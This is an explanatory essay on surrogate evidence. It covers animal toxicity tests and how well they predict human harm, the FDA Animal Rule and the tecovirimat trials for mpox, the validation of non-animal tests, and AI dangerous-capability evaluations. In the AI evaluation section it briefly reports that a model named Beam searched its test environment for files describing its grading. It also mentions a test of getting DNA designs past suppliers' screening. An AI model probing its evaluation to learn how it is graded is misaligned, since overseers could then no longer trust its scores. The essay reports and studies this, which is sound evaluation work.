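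Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, reply that this credits animal tests for safety the drugs already had. By the time a drug reaches animal testing, chemists have screened it with computer models and cell cultures and discarded many bad candidates. Most of the remaining drugs would be harmless at trial doses whatever the animal tests showed. Bailey and Balls argue that researchers should use likelihood ratios to measure what the animal test adds. Monticello and colleagues had also calculated these ratios. The average positive ratio was 2.9 and the average inverse negative ratio was 1.5 to 1.6, while their paper's own rule of thumb was that a ratio should exceed 10 for a test to be called diagnostic. None of the inverse negative ratios reached 10, and 30 of the 36 were 2 or less.

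Defenders also point out that phase I trials very rarely kill anyone. Bailey and Balls answer that these trials give small doses to a few closely watched people, so a low death rate is weak evidence that the earlier animal tests predicted toxicity well.

The two sides are largely describing the same numbers. The sensitivity, specificity and predictive values that Monticello and colleagues report imply that the human side effect in question occurred in about 20 per cent of comparisons. After a clean animal result, the figure was 14 per cent, a fall of almost a third, so a clean result is some evidence of safety. But the chance that the side effect would not occur was already 80 per cent without the animal result, which raised it only to the 86 per cent that Monticello and colleagues emphasise.

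The critics have chosen the better statistic for measuring what the animal test itself contributes, because predictive values can change greatly even when the test does not. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed at 48 and 84 per cent but side effects occurred in 60 per cent of comparisons, the negative predictive value would drop from 86 to 52 per cent.

Cancer drugs come close to this in practice because they harm most of the people who take them. Atkins, George and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, compared animal results with phase I trials for 108 cancer drugs. The median negative predictive value was 0.50. Using the same drugs and animal studies but counting only severe side effects, which are less common, raised the median from 0.52 to 0.71 for dogs and from 0.51 to 0.72 for rats.

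The estimate also depends on the dataset. If the risk before testing is 20 per cent, a clean result in animals lowers it to about 14 per cent using the figures from Monticello and colleagues, but only to 18 per cent using the median ratio for dogs from Bailey and colleagues. One likely reason is that Monticello and colleagues used a few broad organ categories, which make agreement easier because a dog and a patient can have different stomach complaints and still match. Another is that they counted only side effects from phase I, whereas Bailey and colleagues included reports from drugs already on the market, which are taken by enough patients to reveal reactions too rare to appear in a trial. In the data that Olson and colleagues collected, 86 of the 221 human effects first appeared after phase I, and animal tests had predicted those less well than the rest.

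Each side also has an interest in the answer. Employees of an industry consortium and of companies including Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Genentech, Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline wrote the 2017 study. Bailey and Thew worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a campaign group. It helped to fund the study of dogs, as did the Kennel Club and a charity that promotes alternatives to animal experiments. Johnson & Johnson employed Liu and Fan and funded their work, so their finding that clean results are usually weak evidence is more persuasive than the same finding from opponents of animal testing. The same is true of the similar finding by Clark and Steger-Hartmann, who worked for the database's publisher and for the drug company Bayer.

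None of these studies tests the main way companies use a clean result, which is to choose a dose. Toxicologists raise the dose in animals until something goes wrong, and then start people far below that level. The concordance tables record only whether an effect occurred, and Liu and Fan acknowledge that theirs contain nothing about its frequency, its severity or how it changed with dose. When they checked a subset of the data in which animals and people had roughly similar amounts of the drug in their blood, only 94 of the 850 associations were significant. Most of these tables would count a drug that damages the liver in rats at a high dose and in people at a tiny one as a correct prediction, even though a starting dose based on the rats could have harmed people.

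### Drugs that never reach people

If a drug poisons animals badly enough, its developer usually abandons it, and nobody learns what it would have done to people. The top row of the table therefore lacks most of its entries, and the missing drugs are not a random sample.

Multiplying the invented example by ten shows what this does to the statistics. Of 2,100 drugs, 140 are toxic in animals, and 50 of those would be toxic in people. Suppose that companies abandon four out of five of the 140, with no idea which ones would have harmed people. Researchers who later collect the human data will find this:

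| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in animals | 10 | 18 |
| Not toxic in animals | 160 | 1,800 |

The predictive values are still 36 and 92 per cent, but sensitivity appears to have fallen from 24 to 6 per cent, and the negative likelihood ratio has risen from 0.8 to 0.95. The animal test is as good as before, yet a clean result now looks almost uninformative. Bailey and Balls prefer likelihood ratios because these do not depend on how common toxicity is, but they do depend on which drugs companies allow into human trials. This selection could explain some of the weakness that critics find in clean results.

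But companies are more likely to keep a drug if its toxicity in animals was mild or if doctors can manage it in patients, and this also distorts the predictive values. Atkins and colleagues add that when animal tests reveal a serious danger, doctors often take precautions against it in the trial. If the precautions work, no patient is harmed, and the warning is recorded in the table as a false alarm.

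Bailey and colleagues say they reduced the selection problem by including only drugs in the US side-effect database, since all of those had reached the market. This guarantees human data for every drug in the study, but it also excludes every drug dropped because of animal results, so the selection problem remains. Liu and Fan included experimental drugs, which brings in compounds that failed during human trials, but each drug still needed at least one recorded side effect in people. Collecting the missing human data would require giving people drugs that had already poisoned animals.

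### Chemicals that are not medicines

Industrial chemicals are not tested in clinical trials, so researchers have to compare animal experiments with studies of people exposed through work or the environment. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) found 32 systematic reviews comparing animals with people. It excluded 18 for critically low quality, and most of the others did not allow a clear comparison.

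DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, is one of the better cases of animal results predicting human ones. In male rats exposed before birth, it shortened the distance between the anus and the genitals, a sign of disrupted male development. Studies of boys found the same effect, with a reduction of about 4 per cent for each tenfold increase in their mothers' exposure. Mice showed no clear relation between dose and effect, so the prediction for people depended on which rodent was tested. The committee still considered the dose at which people are affected to be uncertain, because the dose given to the rats was known, while the human studies measured DEHP's breakdown products in urine.

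Some harms are hard to compare between animals and people, even in principle. Flame retardants called PBDEs made rats and mice slower to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. In children, a tenfold increase in exposure was associated with an IQ 3.7 points lower. Both results suggest damage to the developing brain, but the pool test and an IQ test don't measure the same thing. The committee concluded that animal tests are generally good at detecting overt harm, such as malformations, tissue damage and cancer, but less good at detecting subtler effects on the developing brain.

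Even for cancer, the answer depends on which substances researchers start with. One study that the committee cites began with 111 agents known to cause cancer in people. It found that tumours often appeared in the same organs in animals, with agreement of 59 per cent for the respiratory system and 100 per cent for the lining of the chest and abdomen. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) describes another study, which began with 287 approved drugs. Cancer tests in rats and mice agreed with the human evidence for only 146 of them. Most of the disagreements were presumably false alarms, because regulators seldom approve a drug that is known to cause cancer. The first study could not detect false alarms because it included only known human carcinogens.

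The committee also examined several of the drug studies, including those by Olson, Monticello, and Clark and Steger-Hartmann. It noted that they relied on conveniently available data and had not assessed the underlying studies for bias, and it advised caution about their conclusions.

### Fialuridine

A concordance table counts a missed case of nausea and a missed case of liver failure equally. Two trials show how much harm a single entry can represent.

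In 1993, researchers gave fialuridine, an antiviral drug, to 15 people with hepatitis B. Peltz and Glenn recount in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that for the first eight weeks the drug acted on the virus with few side effects. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven participants developed liver failure; five of them died and two survived after emergency transplants.

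Animal studies had given no warning of this. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, mice, rats, dogs and monkeys showed no sign of liver injury at doses up to 1,000 times the human one. *TGN1412*, a review of drug-trial disasters, reports damage to the animals' bone marrow and heart, but no sign of injury to the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondrial damage probably caused the patients' liver failure.

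The likely explanation is a transport protein that carries the drug into mitochondria. There is some evidence that human mitochondria have this protein and mouse mitochondria do not. If so, raising the dose in mice could not make up for the difference, because the drug was not reaching the inside of the mitochondria, where it did its damage in people.

A short trial in people had also failed to reveal the danger. Before the fatal trial, 43 patients had taken fialuridine for two or four weeks, and initial examinations showed no sign of liver toxicity. Even in people, a few weeks of treatment was a poor surrogate for several months.

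Researchers later found ways to detect fialuridine's toxicity without giving the drug to patients. In one laboratory system, human liver cells were at least 20 times as sensitive to it as rat liver cells. Peltz and Glenn's group gave the drug to mice whose livers contained human cells, and the mice developed acute liver failure.

### TGN1412

Monkey tests of TGN1412, the antibody that caused a cytokine storm in six volunteers in 2006, also misled researchers, because the monkeys differed from people in a way that a higher dose could not reveal. *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of how researchers convert animal doses into human ones, traces the failure to effector memory T cells, immune cells that respond quickly to threats the body has met before. In the monkeys, these cells lacked the receptor that the drug activates.

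The monkeys therefore showed how much TGN1412 an animal could tolerate if it lacked the cells that made the drug dangerous. They could not have the reaction at any dose, so their results could not be used to work out how large the safety margin needed to be. Dividing the tolerated dose by 500 would have been cautious if monkeys could have the same reaction and people were just more sensitive to it.

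European regulators changed their guidance after the TGN1412 trial. For high-risk biological drugs, developers now start from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that did animals no harm. They also test the drug on human tissue beforehand and treat one volunteer before the others. Bailey and Balls argue that wider use of non-animal tests would have detected the toxicity of both TGN1412 and fialuridine, although researchers showed this only afterwards, when they already knew which reaction to look for.

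## What counts as proof when the human test will not be run?

Doctors learned that fialuridine was dangerous because patients took it, but some medicines may never be tested in people that way. Volunteers can take a smallpox drug to show that it is safe, but showing that it works in people requires patients with smallpox. Regulators who want such a drug in stock before an attack have to decide what other evidence to accept. Toxicologists face a related problem when they want to replace an animal test with one on human cells but have mostly animal results to compare it with.

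### The Animal Rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted animal evidence of efficacy under the Animal Rule since July 2002. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals*, the rule is meant for products against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances that can kill or permanently disable. A developer can use the rule only if human efficacy studies would be unethical and field trials, which study people exposed by an accident or attack, are not feasible. The developer still has to test the product's safety in people.

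FDA's *Product Development Under the Animal Rule* (2015) gives four criteria that a drug must meet. The first is that researchers understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents or reduces it. Steel's process tracing relies on the same kind of knowledge. That knowledge can still be insufficient, since the developers of TGN1412 also had good evidence of a shared mechanism.

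Under the second criterion, the drug must work in more than one species that researchers expect to predict the human response. A single species is enough if it provides a "sufficiently well-characterized animal model", which FDA defined in 2002 as one that researchers have adequately evaluated for its responsiveness. The definition does not require them to have compared the model with humans. FDA also counts the substance and the route of exposure as part of the model, so a monkey that inhales a microbe and one injected with it are different models.

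Under the third criterion, the outcome measured in the animals must be clearly related to the benefit sought in people, generally survival or the prevention of major illness. This guards against the mistake doctors made with extra heartbeats. A drug that lowered the amount of virus in an animal's blood without keeping the animal alive would be a poor candidate.

The fourth criterion is that researchers can choose an effective human dose from data on how the drug moves through the body and acts there, in animals and in people. They typically find the drug level in the blood that protected the animals, then look for a dose that produces at least that level in healthy volunteers. This assumes that the same level protects a sick person equally well.

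If a drug meets all four criteria, FDA considers it reasonable to expect that efficacy in the animals reliably indicates efficacy in people. But the criteria don't require anyone to show how often drugs that passed the same tests went on to work in patients, and for most of these threats there have been too few patients to find out.

FDA considers human evidence where it exists. Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote, worked in poisoned dogs, and doctors had given it to people poisoned by smoke or by swallowing cyanide, though without a control group. The antibiotic levofloxacin worked in African green monkeys with pneumonic plague, and earlier trials had shown that it cured other kinds of pneumonia in people. FDA says the human data in both cases could remove the need for a second animal study to confirm the first.

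FDA's *CDER and CBER Animal Rule Approvals* lists 18 approvals, the latest from October 2024. Five are for anthrax, four for radiation sickness, three for plague, two for smallpox, two for the nerve agent soman, one for cyanide and one for botulism. The two soman approvals are for different forms of the same drug.

Approval also requires the developer to submit a plan for studying the drug's safety and benefit in people, and to carry it out if an emergency makes such a study feasible and ethical. FDA acknowledges that feasibility can change, citing the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when international collaboration made trials possible. Patients must be told that the approval rests on efficacy studies in animals alone.

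### Tecovirimat

Smallpox is an especially awkward case for the rule because people are the only known natural host of the virus, no animal is comparably susceptible, and the disease no longer occurs. FDA therefore allows developers to study related viruses, such as monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits. The evidence for a smallpox drug then depends on substituting both an animal for the patient and a different virus for smallpox.

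Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug made by SIGA Technologies, blocks a protein that these viruses need in order to spread from cell to cell and through the body. The gene for this protein varies little within the group, which is a reason to expect a drug that works against one of the viruses to work against the others. Experimenters tested the drug against lethal infections in four studies of monkeys and two of rabbits. The European Medicines Agency's summary, *Tecovirimat SIGA*, reports that 83 per cent of the monkeys survived when treatment began four days after infection, and 50 per cent survived when it began after six days. None survived without treatment.

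The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in July 2018. The European Union authorised it in January 2022 for both smallpox and mpox, the disease that the monkeypox virus causes in people. Mpox spread around the world later that year, giving researchers a rare chance to compare an approval based on animal studies with results in patients.

Doctors in the United States prescribed tecovirimat to about 7,100 mpox patients under a special access programme, and more than 76 per cent recovered without lasting effects. These early results could not show whether the drug helped, because the programme had no control group and most people recover from mpox without treatment.

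*Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2025) reports PALM007, the first large randomised trial. It enrolled 597 patients with clade I of the virus, the more dangerous of its two main branches. Their median age was 11. All of them received supportive care plus either tecovirimat or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The median time until the skin lesions resolved was 7 days with the drug and 8 with the placebo. Lesions resolved at 1.13 times the placebo rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31), which is compatible with no effect.

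The second large trial, STOMP, tested tecovirimat in adults with clade II mpox, the branch behind the 2022 outbreak. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the 412 participants received the drug. By day 29, lesions had resolved in an estimated 83 per cent of the tecovirimat group and 84 per cent of the placebo group. The drug also did not reduce severe pain or clear the virus faster. ACTG (2026), the clinical trials network that ran STOMP, says enrolment stopped in December 2024 after an interim analysis found no benefit.

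Participants who became severely ill or had severe pain could switch to open-label tecovirimat after six days. According to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*, only nine people in the placebo group switched, too few to explain why the drug showed no benefit over placebo.

EMA's *Assessment report* (2026) also covers two other trials:

| Trial | Virus | People randomised | Median days ill before treatment | Tecovirimat | Placebo |
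|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Clade I | 597 | 6 | Resolved in 7 days | Resolved in 8 days |
| STOMP | Clade II | 412 | 8 | 83% resolved by day 29 | 84% resolved by day 29 |
| UNITY | Clade II | 480 | 9 | Fully healed in 17.5 days | Fully healed in 17.6 days |
| PLATINUM-UK | Clade II | 35 | 7 | Resolved in 6 days | Resolved in 6 days |

PLATINUM-UK recruited fewer than the 500 people it had planned to, so it adds little evidence. The other three trials are large enough to rule out a big effect on healing in the kind of patient they enrolled.

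### Did the monkeys mislead anyone?

There is a simple case that the animal surrogate failed. The EU had authorised tecovirimat for mpox based on studies in monkeys infected with clade I monkeypox virus, and the drug then did not help people infected with the same clade. This comparison should have been easier than the one for smallpox because it only substitutes an animal for the patient. The result was the same in hospitalised Congolese children and in men treated as outpatients on several continents. Joseph Eron, who chairs ACTG, said in a news release quoted by CIDRAP that scientists had widely expected the drug to work.

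SIGA argues that the trials treated people too late. The monkeys got their first dose within six days of infection. The patients got theirs a median of six to nine days after symptoms began, and symptoms begin some time after infection. According to SIGA, the amount of virus in the blood has usually peaked by the time lesions appear in mpox, but peaks later in smallpox. EMA's committee and its outside experts agreed that the peak in mpox tends to come early, though the experts doubted that virus in the blood is a good guide to what happens in the skin.

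The patient data give this defence some support. In PALM007, patients who started tecovirimat within four days of their first symptoms healed at 1.30 times the placebo rate (0.97 to 1.73), while those who started after a week or more healed at 1.03 times that rate. SIGA also compared lesion counts day by day and found clearer differences among people treated early. But the company chose these comparisons after the trial, and patients reported their own dates of onset. In STOMP, a quarter of the participants started within five days, and their results slightly favoured the placebo.

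SIGA also ran a new monkey study with a milder clade II infection that resembles human mpox more closely. Treatment worked best when it began on day 2, before any lesions appeared. Treatment begun on day 5 had a smaller effect on lesions, and treatment begun on day 9 or 13 had none. So monkeys treated late did about as badly as the patients had. However, nobody knows how to match days since a monkey was injected in a vein to days since a patient caught the virus through skin or mucous membranes. If researchers can choose the conversion after seeing the human results, they can make the monkey model fit almost any outcome.

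A better argument for the animal data is that the monkey studies measured death, while the human trials measured how fast sores healed. In one of the original studies, monkeys treated from day 6 had about as many lesions as untreated ones. If that was also the study in which half of the monkeys treated on day 6 survived, as the matching design suggests, then tecovirimat can save lives without reducing the number of lesions. The human trials could not test for this. Only about ten PALM007 patients (1.7 per cent) died, too few to show whether the drug prevented any deaths. In UNITY, 10 people on tecovirimat and 18 on placebo developed new complications, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

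The trials therefore do not show whether tecovirimat saves people from a lethal infection. They do show that it has little or no effect on healing in people who come to a doctor with mpox lesions, the group doctors were giving it to. The animal studies met a demanding standard on survival, the outcome that matters most in smallpox, and regulators and doctors then relied on them for mpox, a milder disease in which few patients die.

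### What regulators decided

EMA's committee recommended in March 2026 that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox, and the European Commission made this binding on 29 May 2026. The committee thought late treatment might well explain the results, but found too little evidence to show that earlier treatment works or how early it would have to start. The drug remains authorised in the EU for smallpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination.

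EMA's *Scientific conclusions* argues that these diseases follow different courses from mpox, so the trials are not directly relevant to them. It adds that, without negative results in patients, the original animal data "should be predictive" of efficacy. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the animal data for smallpox are the same data that led the EU to expect a benefit in mpox. The disappointing results in mpox should lower confidence in the prediction for smallpox, even if the two diseases differ. There are no negative results for smallpox only because nobody has had a patient to test.

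The decision is easier to defend than the reasoning behind it. The trials found no new safety problems, there are few or no other treatments, and after a known smallpox attack doctors would probably start treatment sooner than they did for mpox. A government could reasonably keep the drug in stock even if it now thinks the drug is less likely to work than it thought in 2022. EMA also decided that the product information should state that no human efficacy data exist for smallpox.

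The United States had no mpox approval to withdraw, because doctors there had used tecovirimat for mpox under the access programme. In February 2026, Zucker and colleagues still described the drug as approved for smallpox.

The duty to gather human evidence worked in this case, but the trials also depended on an outbreak and on public money, much of it from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The EU had required SIGA to send yearly updates, and the committee received the trial results through the third yearly review. SIGA must also run a trial if smallpox returns.

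### Checking one surrogate against another

Toxicologists are developing computer models and tests on human cells to replace animals in safety testing. The obvious way to validate these methods is to apply them to chemicals already tested in animals and count how often the results agree. Animal results are plentiful, but they are themselves a surrogate for effects in humans, and this comparison treats them as correct.

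Repeating an animal test on the same chemical does not always give the same result. In *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR) Outperforming Animal Test Reproducibility*, Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018) looked at chemicals that had gone through the same standard animal test more than once. The chance of getting the same result again was between 78 and 96 per cent, depending on the test.

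This limits how well any new test can score. Suppose that each run of an animal test gives the right answer for that species with probability q, and that errors are independent. Two runs then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If two runs of the same animal test agree 80 per cent of the time, a single run is right about 89 per cent of the time. A new test that was always right about the animal would therefore match a single animal result only about 89 per cent of the time, and a regulator who demanded 95 per cent agreement would reject it. Averaging repeated animal tests would raise the maximum possible agreement, but would use more animals.

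Repetition does nothing about errors that the animal makes every time because it differs from people. To find those, researchers need human data.

### Skin allergy, where human data exist

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, which means that exposure can make a person allergic, so that later contact causes a rash. The usual animal test, the local lymph node assay, measures the immune response of mice after experimenters put the chemical on their ears. Experimenters have also tested many substances on volunteers' skin, which can leave a person with an allergy but is far less dangerous than poisoning, so toxicologists have an unusually direct record of the harm the mouse test is meant to predict.

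The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines regulators in many countries accept, used both kinds of data for its *Guideline No. 497* (2021). The guideline describes ways to combine non-animal tests using a fixed rule, so the result does not depend on expert judgement. The simplest combination uses three tests, each covering one early step towards an allergy: the chemical binds to proteins, skin cells react, and immune cells become active. If two of the three tests agree, their result becomes the overall result.

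Judged against the human data, this rule correctly identified roughly nine in ten of the sensitisers and a similar share of the harmless chemicals. The mouse test identified slightly more of the sensitisers but only about a fifth of the harmless chemicals. The figures for harmless chemicals are uncertain because the human data included only about ten of them. Experimenters had also often tested only one concentration on volunteers, so a substance that appeared harmless might have caused an allergy at a higher one.

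The choice of reference can determine which test looks better. Suppose the mouse test flags 47 of 50 sensitisers and 39 of 50 harmless chemicals. A new test that was always right about people would agree with the mouse test on 47 sensitisers and 11 harmless chemicals, or 58 of the 100. A test that copied all the mouse test's mistakes would agree on all 100, so a regulator with only mouse data would choose it even though it was wrong about 42 chemicals.

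For skin allergy, the OECD could avoid this mistake because test data from human volunteers already existed. Toxicologists have no such data for most industrial chemicals that might damage the liver or the developing brain.

### A liver on a chip

Medicines are an exception, because some have injured patients after passing their animal tests. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart and colleagues (2022) used such drugs to test Emulate's Liver-Chip, a small device in which human liver cells grow beside channels of flowing fluid. Doctors already knew from patients which of the 27 drugs in the study damage the liver. The team tested the drugs on 870 chips without knowing which drug was which. Some of the harmful drugs had a much safer close chemical relative in the study, as the antibiotic trovafloxacin did in levofloxacin, which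 made the test harder to pass by recognising a broad chemical type.

The chip identified 87 per cent of the harmful drugs and raised no false alarms. Taken at face value, those figures mean that a clean result would lower a 10 per cent risk of liver damage to about 1.4 per cent, a much larger reduction than a clean result in dogs usually justifies.

That estimate is probably too favourable. Even if ten of the 27 drugs had been harmless, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26 per cent. Most of the drugs were also clear cases, which years of use had shown to be harmful or fairly safe. A new compound is more likely to fall in between. Emulate employed many of the researchers, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

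The study also cannot show that the chip is better than animals overall. Many of the harmful drugs in the set reached patients because animal tests had not stopped them, so the set contains the failures of animal testing and few of its successes. Nobody knows how the chip would have done on the drugs that companies dropped because of animal results. A fairer test would run chips and animals side by side on new drugs, then follow those drugs into human trials.

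### The FDA's plan to use fewer animals

FDA policy is moving ahead of that evidence. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests before human trials in December 2022. In April 2025 FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412. Developers design many of these for human targets, and an animal's version of the target may respond differently or not at all.

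The roadmap encourages developers to submit results from cell tests and computer models alongside their animal data. If they do, FDA will have the side-by-side comparisons that the liver-chip study could not provide, and can check both kinds of results against the first human trials. In December 2025 the agency followed up with draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or skip the usual six-month monkey studies. Those studies would then no longer supply comparisons, so the comparisons need to be collected before the studies are dropped.

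These changes concern safety, which human trials eventually test. The efficacy of drugs against smallpox or nerve agents, however, may never be tested in humans. For these drugs, FDA treats laboratory results on cells only as supporting evidence, and the Animal Rule still requires well-controlled efficacy studies in animals.

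## What do AI dangerous-capability tests measure in place of the harm?

AI developers have no equivalent of the infected monkey, so they rely on proxy tasks. They use five main kinds, from the furthest from a real attack to the closest:

| Proxy | What testers record | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | How many questions the model answers correctly | The model knows what a laboratory worker would need to ask |
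| Plan graded by experts | Experts' ratings of a plan made with the model | The model gives advice as good as a specialist's |
| Written uplift study | Scores of people with and without the model | The model makes people better at planning |
| Harmless stand-in scenario | How well teams solve a comparable problem that is safe to solve | The model can replace scarce specialists |
| Hands-on laboratory study | Whether people complete harmless procedures | The model helps people do the work as well as describe it |

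### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can score automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is one of the most widely used in this field. Its questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg explain that the questions often depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own sub-fields.

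Models now score more than twice as high as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent, according to its April 2026 system card. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 52 per cent for Beam, a model that anyone can download and run, on the 107 VCT questions that need no image. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on those questions.

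The experts' low scores partly reflect strict marking. In the format Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly would get full marks on only about 26 per cent of six-statement questions. An expert score of 22 per cent therefore doesn't mean that virologists know only a fifth of their subject, or that a model scoring 57 per cent knows more than twice as much as they do.

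A model that beats virologists at troubleshooting might be able to guide a beginner as a virologist would. But a test question describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous.

Ho and Berg trust VCT more than LAB-Bench and WMDP, the two other benchmarks developers used most in 2025. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that the question writers inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version. The questions in WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resemble a science quiz. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

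Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT in 2026, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

Refusals can distort scores much more. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on two of its biology benchmarks, but did better than other models on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of questions and gets 70 per cent of the rest right. Its overall score is 28 per cent, so it would look less knowledgeable than a model that answers everything and gets 40 per cent right. Scoring only the answered questions would mean comparing models on different sets of questions. Developers such as Anthropic often avoid both problems by testing a version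 of the model without its safeguards.

### Computer tasks

In some automated tests, a model has to complete a piece of work. In two tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio and others, an AI agent plans, from start to finish, how to acquire a pathogen. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

Testing whether a model can complete a task seems closer to measuring the harm than asking it questions, but only if the scoring separates work that would succeed from work that would fail. SecureBio has a test of whether models can get designs past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but Anthropic no longer trusts the test as a proxy and plans to drop it. The automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't. When Reflection AI ran its version of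 the test, a model's score depended largely on whether it chose a strategy that the grading rubric covered. Beam also searched its test environment for files that might describe the grading, but found nothing useful.

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has a harmless design task with a firmer standard of success. A model studies measurements of some unpublished RNA sequences, predicts how well others will work, and proposes better ones. Dyno scores the answers against the sequences' true function. Since 2018, 57 specialists have taken the same test, and Mythos Preview's average was above their 75th percentile on both prediction and design, but below the best of them. Anthropic says this skill is necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences.

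Even this score may understate what the model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing of Mythos 5.1, notes that the model had a budget of a million tokens of text, which cost about $50. The human specialists had two to three hours, and the review estimates that comparable researchers earn $150 to $250 an hour. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise it or show how the score changes with it.

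### Plans graded by experts

Experts can judge things that an automatic scorer misses, such as whether a plan makes sense as a whole. In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker, work through a scenario with the model and rate its help. More than a dozen specialists did this with Mythos Preview. On their scale, 0 means the model is no better than a textbook or a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it is comparable to consulting a world-leading one. The median rating was 2. Two of the biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

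Anthropic treats a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help people with basic training make a known weapon. For novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them.

These ratings have no comparison group, so each expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. Several experts said that Mythos Preview helped most with subjects the user knew least about, but one of them cautioned that users may not notice errors outside their own field. Experts can also disagree widely. Of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. The outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, but objected that this conclusion rested mainly on subjective ratings, possibly from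 fewer than ten people, and that no independent body had checked it.

In another exercise, ten biologists with PhD-level training who were not weapons specialists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have counted a single plan as notable if the graders thought it was credible and substantially improved by the model, but none met that standard. The graders found technical gaps even in the best plans, and cases where the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so the graders had to judge its contribution by reading the plans.

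### Uplift studies and the uplift ratio

Human uplift studies supply the missing comparison group. In an early one, RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. It randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts scored the plans, and those made with AI were not significantly more viable. OpenAI ran a written study in the same period with 100 participants, half biologists with PhDs and half students. Those who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

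Developers often summarise such a study with the uplift ratio,

U = average score with AI / average score without AI.

In Anthropic's 2025 acquisition-planning trial, the group with only the internet averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had said that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg found this puzzling, because five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent. If scores could not exceed 100 per cent, even a model that gave every participant a perfect plan would have reached a ratio of only 4. The system card did not give the range of possible scores. Although the measured ratio was below 5, Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

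A low baseline, by contrast, can make a small gain look large when uplift is expressed as a ratio. If a model raises people's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the uplift ratio is 10. If it raises the chance from 30 to 60 per cent, the ratio is only 2, although the model adds 30 successes per hundred attempts instead of about one. The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody succeeds without AI.

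Small groups make this worse. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance of success without a model and a 20 per cent chance with it, a true ratio of 4. In a comparison group of ten, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody succeeds, in which case the ratio can't be calculated. If one person succeeds in that group and two succeed in an equally large group with the model, the measured ratio is 2. Reporting both groups' scores and the difference between them avoids the division, but the estimate is still imprecise.

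In its trial of Beam, Reflection AI recruited 20 people with no scientific education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with no other resources. One expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, so the results depended heavily on that person's judgment. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

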